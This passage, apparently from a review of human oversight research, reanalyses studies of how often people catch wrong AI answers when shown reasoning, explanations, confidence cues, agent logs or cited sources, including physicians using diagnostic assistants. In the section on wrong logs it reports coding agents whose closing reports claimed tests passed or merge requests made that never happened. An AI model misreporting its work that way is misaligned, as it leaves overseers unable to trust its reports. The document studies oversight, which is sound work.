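The paper's appendix compares every other condition with the two-sided one, so it never tests the reasoning text against no explanation. A simple calculation from the counts gives a rough idea of the uncertainty:

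| Reasoning text minus answer only | Difference (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | +15 | +2 to +28 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | −14 to +14 |
| Gap between them | +15 | −4 to +34 |

These intervals treat every judgement as independent, but each person made eight, so the true intervals are probably wider. The reasoning text may therefore have made people noticeably better or worse at catching wrong answers, and the improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones could be due to chance.

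An experiment would need about 390 judgements of wrong answers per group, or roughly 100 people judging four each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in how often people accept wrong answers. With 25 people per group, the change would have to be about 20 points for the same chance of detection.

The evidence for two-sided explanations is slightly stronger. In the appendix's statistical model, which allows for differences between people and between problems, people were more accurate with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone (p = 0.032). The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided justification as with the two-sided one (p = 0.017). These are the only two significant results among the 12 comparisons for accuracy and acceptance. Neither would be significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold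 by the number of tests.

In the same appendix's comparison of raw percentages, the intervals for both of these differences include zero. The model's intervals are narrower than those from the raw counts, which is odd because allowing for differences between people normally makes them wider. Accuracy also didn't differ between the two-sided version and the reasoning text, at about 60% each. This study doesn't establish that the two-sided format works, but the format is worth testing again with more people.

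### People who knew the problem

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Those who knew it gave their own answer first. The table shows the percentage of judgements that were correct, with false trust in brackets.

| What people saw | Knew it | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
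| Answer only | 80.0 (29.2) | 47.4 (51.0) | 46.7 (54.3) |
| Reasoning text | 63.6 (33.3) | 61.7 (41.3) | 58.9 (43.9) |
| Summary | 79.2 (21.4) | 51.8 (44.9) | 57.0 (48.1) |
| Case for | 76.9 (33.3) | 61.0 (37.3) | 51.2 (53.6) |
| Case for and against | 61.5 (28.6) | 64.0 (35.7) | 56.7 (45.9) |

People who knew the solution did well with no explanation, which makes sense because they could compare R1's answer with their own. They did worse with the reasoning text and the two-sided explanation. This is weak evidence that reading a long argument leads knowledgeable people to abandon a sound judgement, because the paper doesn't give the number of judgements in each cell. Percentages such as 76.9 (10 of 13, or 20 of 26) suggest that the first column is based on small numbers.

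People who couldn't solve a problem did slightly worse than chance when they saw only the answer, and better when they also saw any of the explanations. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for people who aren't confident of solving a problem. Those explanations did best among people who thought they might solve it, but the reasoning text did slightly better on both measures among people who could not.

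If the pattern is real, the value of the reasoning depends on what the reviewer already knows. An engineer who knows which card mlx5_1 is can reject "hardware failure" from the answer alone. An engineer who has never seen that type of machine has more to gain from the reasoning but is less able to spot its errors.

### When an explanation feels helpful

After each judgement, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Only the reasoning text and its summary came from R1's run. Participants found the reasoning text helpful 56.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided justification, even though a different model wrote that justification without access to R1's reasoning. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that such ratings measure plausibility.

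The paper reports acceptance, accuracy and false trust separately for explanations that people found helpful and those they found unhelpful. Those percentages are enough to calculate how many wrong and right answers people rejected in each case.

| What people saw | Found helpful: wrong answers rejected | Found helpful: right answers rejected | Not helpful: wrong answers rejected | Not helpful: right answers rejected |
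|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | 8 of 51 (16%) | 7 of 62 (11%) | 38 of 49 (78%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |
| Summary | 18 of 62 (29%) | 11 of 66 (17%) | 31 of 38 (82%) | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| Case for | 33 of 82 (40%) | 18 of 84 (21%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Case for and against | 36 of 66 (55%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

People caught 46% of R1's wrong answers overall. They caught only 8 of 51 when they felt that the reasoning text had shown them how R1 got its answer, compared with 38 of 49 when they felt it hadn't.

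Participants judged the answer before they rated the explanation, so their judgments may have influenced their ratings. Someone who had just decided that an answer was wrong had a reason to call the reasoning unhelpful. The ratings therefore don't establish that understanding the reasoning makes people credulous.

Whether people found the reasoning helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. R1 was wrong in 45% of the cases where people found its reasoning text helpful and in 56% of those where they didn't. A reviewer who rejected every answer whose reasoning seemed unhelpful would have caught 49 of 100 wrong answers and rejected 38 of 100 right ones. With two-sided explanations, finding the text helpful was much less closely associated with accepting the answer, perhaps because part of the text argued against it.

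### Bad reasoning for a right answer

People may respond to flaws in reasoning without being able to spot wrong answers. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to judge six of a model's answers to factual questions, each with a rationale that was either sound or flawed. Participants accepted 94% of the answers with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones.

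An 86% acceptance rate for flawed reasoning is less alarming than it sounds, because flawed reasoning can accompany a correct answer. In one example, the model was asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast and correctly answered that it is not. The rationale first placed Miami in California, then noted that the city is on the Atlantic and concluded that it is not on the West Coast. Anyone who knows where Miami is should accept this answer and ignore the rationale.

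The experiment therefore tests whether people react to bad reasoning, not whether they detect wrong answers. If the other questions followed the same pattern, the drop from 94% to 86% came from people rejecting right answers that were paired with bad arguments. One participant reported becoming more wary when the answer seemed right but the reasoning didn't match it. That wariness might be useful when reviewing an agent's diagnosis, where a bad argument is at least weak evidence that the conclusion is wrong. It made no difference whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or only when the person clicked a button.

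In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people directly whether a model's reasoning contained an error. Each person saw one picture with a short scenario, the model's judgement of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its reasoning. In most cases, the researchers had planted an error in the reasoning.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
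|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission of an important premise or step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Park and colleagues found that people noticed contradictions and invented details much more often than omissions, which resemble a diagnosing agent's failure to fetch evidence. Omissions were also the most common error they found in the unedited reasoning of six models that work with images.

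Agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82, and people who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. The paper takes this as a sign that people who like a conclusion stop scrutinising the argument. That may be so, but the same pattern would appear if people who noticed an error then trusted the model less. Participants answered the question about errors first, which makes this explanation at least as likely. Moral judgements also have no answer key, so the study can't measure how many wrong verdicts participants would have rejected.

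### A sentence of confidence

Sun and colleagues also varied how the rationale ended. Some rationales ended with "I feel very certain about how I think about this question," some with a sentence expressing hesitation, and some with neither. People accepted 96% of answers with the confident sentence, 91% with neither and 84% with the hesitant one. The 12-point difference between confidence and hesitation was larger than the 8-point difference between sound and flawed reasoning, even though the researchers had assigned the sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound.

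Park and colleagues instead changed the wording throughout the reasoning to sound confident ("definitely", "obvious") or hedged ("might", "perhaps"). Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone cut the odds that a person would report an error by about 39%, but it had no measurable effect on agreement or trust. Confidence therefore changed people's decisions in the first experiment but their scrutiny in the second, and the tasks and wording differed too much to say why.

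Stating a system's certainty as a number can have a similar effect. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed people a fact-checking system's predictions, each with a stated certainty. People used 62.6% of the predictions with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of those below. The researchers had chosen the claims so that predictions were equally likely to be right at high and low certainty, so following the stated certainty could not improve people's decisions.

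Outside an experiment, following a model's stated confidence is sensible if the model is right more often when it reports higher confidence, but even then it may not help much. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy without making their decisions more accurate. People still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at the same level of confidence. If an agent reports every hardware fault it diagnoses as "90% likely", the scores don't help the reviewer find the case where the real cause is a misconfigured setting.

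### Justifications, sources and evidence

Larger experiments support the finding that one-sided justifications raise acceptance of wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions about obscure facts, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations when prompted to explain why a given answer was correct, much as DeepSeek V3 did for the exam problems.

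| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of an earlier group had answered correctly. The differences between rows are more informative. Averaged over answers with and without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7. Explanations therefore made people more likely to accept answers in general, but barely better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

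Kim and colleagues note that Si and colleagues (2024) had already reported the same tendency in a study with 16 people per condition. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI, largely on trials where it was wrong, and barely changed their overall accuracy. That analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Contradictions probably help people reject wrong answers, but only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained one,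 and Kim and colleagues had not inserted them deliberately, so the difference could partly reflect which three questions they were.

Sources had the most useful effect, because they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source. Those who clicked rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when people had sources but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and they still accepted most of the wrong answers.

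Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach by showing two documents in the same window as each prediction. Their 208 participants judged eight claims, four of which came with a wrong prediction, and chose whether to use the prediction or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and its certainty score.

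| What people saw with the evidence | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can see the evidence. Their results are compatible with this, but also with a small increase in over-reliance like the one Kim and colleagues found.

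People in the fact-checking study rejected 64% of the wrong predictions and 27% of the right ones. In the exam study, people who saw the reasoning text rejected a similar share of right answers (25%) but only 46% of the wrong ones. Having the evidence at hand could explain the difference, but everyone in the fact-checking study had it, so there was no group without it for comparison. Choosing "do more research" is also easier than declaring an answer wrong, which could explain some of the difference too.

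The explanations did lead people to read less. Of those who saw only the verdict and certainty, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had an explanation. Reading less did no measurable harm when the two documents were short and the explanations quoted from them, but a reviewer who skips the logs because the agent has already summarised them takes a bigger risk.

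## Can users find errors in the long log of an agent's actions?

Most people in those experiments had a single explanation to read. An agent that browses the web leaves a long list of separate actions, often with screenshots, and its user may come back to that list after doing something else. In a controlled study, people checking such logs caught just over half of the agent's wrong answers. A redesigned interface made them faster and more confident, but it didn't help them catch more errors.

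### The price of an aquarium ticket

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser for its user. The agent's log contains the planned steps, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots that open when the user clicks an action. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

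In the first study, people had the agent do three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The tasks were to order a pizza, list the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at the recipe list and 10 of 12 at the aquarium calculation, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

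In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them found the correct price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted default assumptions like this one as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so they would have counted more errors under a stricter standard.

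These results are for the person and the agent together, so they aren't detection rates. Someone could notice an error and fail to fix it, or decide it didn't matter. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough".

Nine of the 12 participants found the log's text, screenshots or plans too long, repetitive or hard to understand. Several focused on the final result, or opened the log only if the result looked odd. This saves time but is unlikely to expose an estimated ticket price, because a total that includes an estimate looks the same as any other.

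Much of a log is irrelevant to checking the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled every step in 96 runs of web agents. The average run had 12.3 steps, and only 3.1 of them (25%) held evidence for the answer. The rest were steps such as page loads, scrolling, abandoned searches and failed clicks. A log cut down to the steps with evidence would be much quicker to read. But the labelling rules excluded failed attempts, so the shorter log would omit a failed search for the youth price, which could warn a reader that the agent had estimated that price.

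### A process that looks reasonable

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three shorter presentations of the log. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, reviewed finished runs in which Magentic-UI used GPT-4o. They judged each result as correct, incorrect or "insufficient information". The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and kept the full log available. The counts in this table are inferred from the paper's percentages.

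| Design | What it shows | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time on wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions, in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 427 s |
| Citation | A written justification, with phrases linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 294 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 542 s |

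This is weak evidence for the specification, because each design had different tasks and only two wrong results. In one specification task, the agent reported that no gym near Tompkins Square Park in New York had classes before 7 a.m., which many people would immediately doubt. In one flowchart task, it linked to the wrong files for the dog genome, an error that is much harder to spot. "Insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgement for both wrong results in the citation design, but for only one of the two in each of the other designs.

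People took longest with the specification and went back to the full log eight times, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. The specification may therefore have helped partly by leading people back to the log.

Six of the 12 people justified accepting a wrong result by saying that the process seemed reasonable. One believed the answer because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical."

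A sensible process is poor evidence that an answer is right when wrong runs often have one too. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of an agent's runs end wrong, and that the process looks sensible in 90% of the right runs and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 53%. An agent can plan to look up a ticket price, open the correct page and copy the wrong figure, and a flowchart would contain the same box as if it had copied the right one.

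Looking at the process did help when the agent had skipped a step. One task was to find hikes recommended by people with children, and a participant saw that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. Participants also struggled when a summary left out the process. One said that the specification left the context "very torn apart", and another had trouble with the citations because they could show the steps in reverse order.

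### Thirteen of 24 in both conditions

The third study compared the ordinary log with an interface that combined the earlier ideas. The new interface added a list of requirements to the log, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked each item to highlighted passages in the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished GPT-5 runs, four in each interface. Half of the runs had wrong results. Participants had about five minutes per task and could search the web freely.

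Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary log and 77.1% with the new interface. The paper doesn't report how many wrong results people caught, but we can use its results table to work this out for the new interface. Each condition had 48 judgements, 24 of them about wrong results, so 35 judgements were correct with the ordinary log and 37 with the new interface. The table has no entry for rejecting a right result with the new interface, so people using it must have accepted all 24 right results and caught 13 of the 24 wrong ones.

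For the ordinary log, the average times settle the matter. If people caught 13 wrong results, missed 11, accepted 22 right results and rejected two, the overall average should be

(13 × 270.79 + 11 × 251.85 + 22 × 208.39 + 2 × 151.31) ÷ 48 = 232.87 seconds

That exactly matches the paper's average, and no other split of the 35 correct judgements does. The confidence scores are also consistent with these counts.

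| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught (reconstructed) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Right results rejected (reconstructed) | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 |
| False trust (reconstructed) | 11 of 33 (33%) | 11 of 35 (31%) |
| Average time when catching a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching a wrong result (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing a wrong result (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
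| Confidence when accepting a right result (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

So the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. The detection rate was the same, and well below the nine in ten planted errors that readers caught in solutions of about four steps. But the study is too small to rule out a real effect on detection. If the judgements are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 28 percentage points worse to 28 better.

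Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that people found errors an average of 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but the interval around that effect includes zero. The rise in confidence among people who missed an error is slightly better supported. That effect was large (Hedges' g, the difference measured in standard deviations, was 0.85), but its interval starts at 0.01 and it is based on 11 misses in each condition.

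The new interface may have another problem, shown in the bottom two rows of the table. People who accepted a result using the ordinary log were much more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, but those using the new interface were about equally confident either way. Rechecking the least confident acceptances would therefore have found errors efficiently with the ordinary log, but would have gained almost nothing with the new interface. With so few misses, this difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it matters to any organisation that uses reviewers' confidence to decide what to recheck.

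The *HANSEL* study found a similar pattern. HANSEL picks out the web pages an agent relied on and shows them live, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an interface that offered the step-by-step log and links to sources. Fourteen people did eight tasks each and had to submit the correct answer, not just notice an error.

When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted the right one in 17 of 28 cases (60.7%) with the log and 19 of 28 (67.9%) with HANSEL. The study found no significant difference in overall accuracy. On the tasks they got right, people took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the log. Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 with the log.

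Screen recordings from the *HANSEL* study show that in 40 of the 42 cases where people got the right answer with the log, they left the interface and looked things up in their own browser. Some started there and redid the task from scratch, while others repeated the agent's sorting and filtering step by step. Many people in the Magentic-UI study also did the tasks themselves. The detection rates therefore partly measure how well people can find a ticket price or a film rating on the web. Engineers can't usually repeat an agent's investigation of a cloud failure in five minutes, so the same kind of log might well help them less.

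### Checking what is easy to check

Nine of the 12 people in the third Magentic-UI study checked the parts of a task where correctness was clear, such as the arithmetic, and several compared the screenshots with the text. They often missed errors elsewhere. In a task about annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art, the agent gave the saving as $195 instead of $265. Someone can confirm the subtraction in such a problem without learning whether the agent started from the right prices. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

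The green ticks could make this worse. The researchers placed them by hand to match the agent's log, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. These ticks repeated the agent's mistake in a more convincing form, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence. Their study, which used a simulated interface, does not show how people would respond to ticks from a checker that tested each requirement against the website itself.

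A larger study of programming separates the effect of checking the wrong things from the effect of a long log. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. They had no long log to read, since they reviewed the agent's code and could run it. In two of each person's six tasks, the code had a defect that the supplied tests did not expose. Although the instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code, people fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

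Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages.)

The largest drop was between the first two stages. In 23 cases, people only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. People also had to recognise the error when the evidence revealed it, and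 they failed to do so in five of the 35 cases with such evidence.

Confidence again didn't reliably indicate whether people had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 attempts where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator. People averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This difference doesn't show that more time would have helped people catch more defects, because fixing a defect also takes time.

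People detected errors in 10 of 36 cases in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first solutions did. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks addressed the requirements. But the effect of seeing the agent fail may be brief. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is tentative because it comes from only six people. If it holds up, reviewers of a mostly reliable agent would be less watchful most of the time.

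### When the log itself is wrong

Reading the log more carefully doesn't help when the log itself is wrong. In the one failed pizza order, the agent recorded adding three items to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

*AgentStepper* (2026) describes a similar case in software. An agent tried to repair a Java library, and its editing tool returned a success message although a bug had kept the change from reaching the code. Twelve students and doctoral researchers, who knew that the agent had failed, had 12 minutes to find this bug and another 12 to find one in a second agent that had also failed. They found the bug in two of 12 attempts with the ordinary logs, and in six of ten with a debugger that showed the actual changes to the files.

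The two groups did about equally well at following what an agent had done. On 14 questions about a third agent's run, the median scores were 64% with the logs and 67% with the debugger. The people with logs may therefore have lacked a particular piece of information more than an understanding of the run, though the questions concerned a different agent. The evidence for the debugger is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a significant advantage on each bug, but for both bugs, one of six people succeeded with the logs and three of five with the debugger. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.24 for that difference.

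Summaries of the log can also be wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with the recorded tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of its session's actions.

A report has to leave out most actions, but some reports also claimed actions that the agent had not taken. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a request to merge its changes, but the log contained no command that would have done so. A reader can catch both errors by searching the log for the command each claim would require, which takes much less effort than reading the whole log. This works only if the reader thinks of the right command and the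 log is complete.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log. If so, a summary could make a messy run look like the reasonable process that people are inclined to trust. But part of this finding comes from how the reports were scored. The score is the share of the report's steps that match the plan in order, minus the share that match the log. It can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, because if the agent carried out the whole plan in order, any steps that match the plan also match the log. The correlation of 0.55 between departure and score therefore overstates how much the reports themselves drifted from the log.

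### When people know where to look

People do better with a log when someone has already narrowed the search. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people ten excerpts from coding-agent sessions. Each excerpt came with one multiple-choice question about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. With the agent's ordinary log, people answered 76% of the questions correctly and took an average of 99.7 seconds. With a diagram of the steps, they answered 95% correctly in an average of 44.0 seconds.

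The 76% is higher than the detection rates for web agents, but the task was easier because people read a short excerpt, the question told them what to look for, and one of the listed options was right. They never had to decide whether a finished run was suspect. The diagram's advantage was also in finding and understanding something in a log, which may not carry over to noticing that an answer is wrong.

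People who know that an agent failed may still be unable to find the cause in its log. In Joshi's *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), ten technical participants averaged 42% for naming the cause from a raw trace, and ten non-technical participants averaged 18%. With a structured explanation of the failure, the averages were 89% and 76%. This is weak evidence about how well people find errors, because each person saw only one failure in each format, and participants could score well by repeating the cause named in the structured explanation. The paper also doesn't explain how it gave partial credit, which it must have done because marking ten answers right or wrong would give an average that is a multiple of 10%.

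## Do physicians and on-call engineers catch wrong diagnoses?

Experts have an advantage over many of the people in those studies, because someone who already knows the answer can reject a wrong diagnosis without finding the faulty step. Physicians catch errors this way, but they also abandon right answers after seeing an agent's wrong one. In a 2026 study of dermatology questions, physicians answering alone were right on 52% of the questions the agent got wrong. After seeing the agent's answer, they were right on 34%. One recent study of on-call engineers asked what they thought of an agent's summaries, and another tracked how long incidents stayed open, but neither gives a comparable figure.

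### An agent that cites its sources

Chanda and colleagues built an agent called CORA to answer dermatology questions. One model plans a search of clinical guidelines and a textbook, and searches again if it rates the results insufficient, for up to three rounds. A second model, Llama 4 Scout, reads the ten best passages, picks an answer and lists the passages it used. The physicians saw the answer and the cited passages, but not the search.

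Each of the 46 physicians worked through 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

1. Answer the question alone.
2. See CORA's answer and mark each cited passage as supporting it or not.
3. Keep the first answer or change it.

The researchers hid the sources' names so that reputation would not influence the physicians' judgments, and never told the physicians whether an answer was right.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Over 736 decisions (one physician answering one question), they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

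The average hides a large difference between the questions that CORA got right and those it got wrong. The paper doesn't report accuracy for each group, but its counts are enough to work it out:

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right alone | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right after seeing CORA | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

On the questions CORA got wrong, physicians did worse with the agent than without it. Their detection rate was at least 34% and could be considerably higher, because in the 44 decisions where both CORA and the physician were wrong at first, the physician could have rejected CORA's answer and still chosen another wrong option.

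CORA was wrong in only 17 of the 23 cases where an answer was overturned. In the other six, the physician abandoned a right answer that CORA had agreed with. People sometimes switch from a right answer to a wrong one regardless of the agent's answer, so CORA may not have caused all of the 17 either.

CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, more than the physicians got right with its help. They ended up right in 31 decisions where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 67 where it was right. If all errors were equally harmful, the physicians would have done better to accept CORA's answer every time. In a clinic, some errors are more harmful than others, and the study didn't measure harm. Still, a physician reviewing an agent that is usually right has to be quite selective about overruling it.

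### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

What the physicians did when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported its answer.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

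The counts in the bottom row are small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The 95% intervals run from 17% to 53% with a supportive citation and from 79% to 100% without one, far enough apart that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much of the difference the citations caused, because Chanda and colleagues measured perceived support rather than controlling it. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer and recording their own. Physicians who were sure of their first answer may have dismissed passages that less confident colleagues would have accepted. They were told to judge the passages independently of whether they thought CORA was right, but that is hard to do. The ratings may therefore partly reflect whether the physicians were already persuaded.

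The study also had no group without citations, so it can't show whether citations made physicians better or worse at catching errors overall. The lay participants who checked Theta's answers accepted fewer wrong ones when the answers came with sources. But Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues (2025) in which even random citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers. These results are compatible if sources that plainly fail to support an answer make readers more suspicious, while sources that look supportive reassure them. Which effect is larger would depend on how often wrong answers come with sources that look supportive. In the bottom row, the sources looked supportive in nearly half of the 48 decisions.

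The physicians had some reason to rely on the citations. Three of them rated each of 192 questions, and the majority view of the citations was a fairly good guide to whether CORA was right. The reported percentages imply that CORA was right on 143 of the 154 questions where the majority found a supportive citation and on 25 of the other 38. Rejecting those 38 answers would have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers but also discarded 25 of the 168 right ones.

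The other 11 wrong answers are harder to catch. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that answers the question. Similarly, an agent that blamed the hardware in the mlx5_1 case could easily cite a genuine, accurate manual page on failed InfiniBand cards, but the page would not be evidence that this card had failed.

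CORA was more accurate with GPT-5 than with Llama 4 Scout. On the larger set of questions from which the study drew its sample, it answered 93.0% correctly with GPT-5 and about 87% with Llama 4 Scout. Physicians would have fewer wrong answers to catch with a stronger model, but nobody has repeated the experiment with one to see whether the remaining errors would look better supported.

### Bad advice, good advice and no advice

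Physicians followed wrong computer advice before language models began giving medical advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

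In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect, according to Bokov, Panin and colleagues' summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). They also cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues (2023), in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

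Training might help physicians catch wrong diagnoses where explanations don't. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

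| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

Only half of the cases had planted errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large as the table suggests. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, physicians with flawed recommendations got the first-choice diagnosis right in about 62% of the altered cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may be larger still.

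So trained physicians remain vulnerable to bad advice, but the trial doesn't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without the model, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping physicians rather than bad advice misleading them.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that can separate these effects. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation and produced diagnoses, but the physician saw them in 140 consultations, chosen at random. In the other 120, comparing the physicians' diagnoses with the assistant's unseen suggestions shows how often they would have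 agreed anyway.

The table gives the share of consultations in which the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestion. The top row is based on the assumption that the suggestion was right whenever the researchers didn't count it as wrong.

| | Suggestion shown | Suggestion hidden | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
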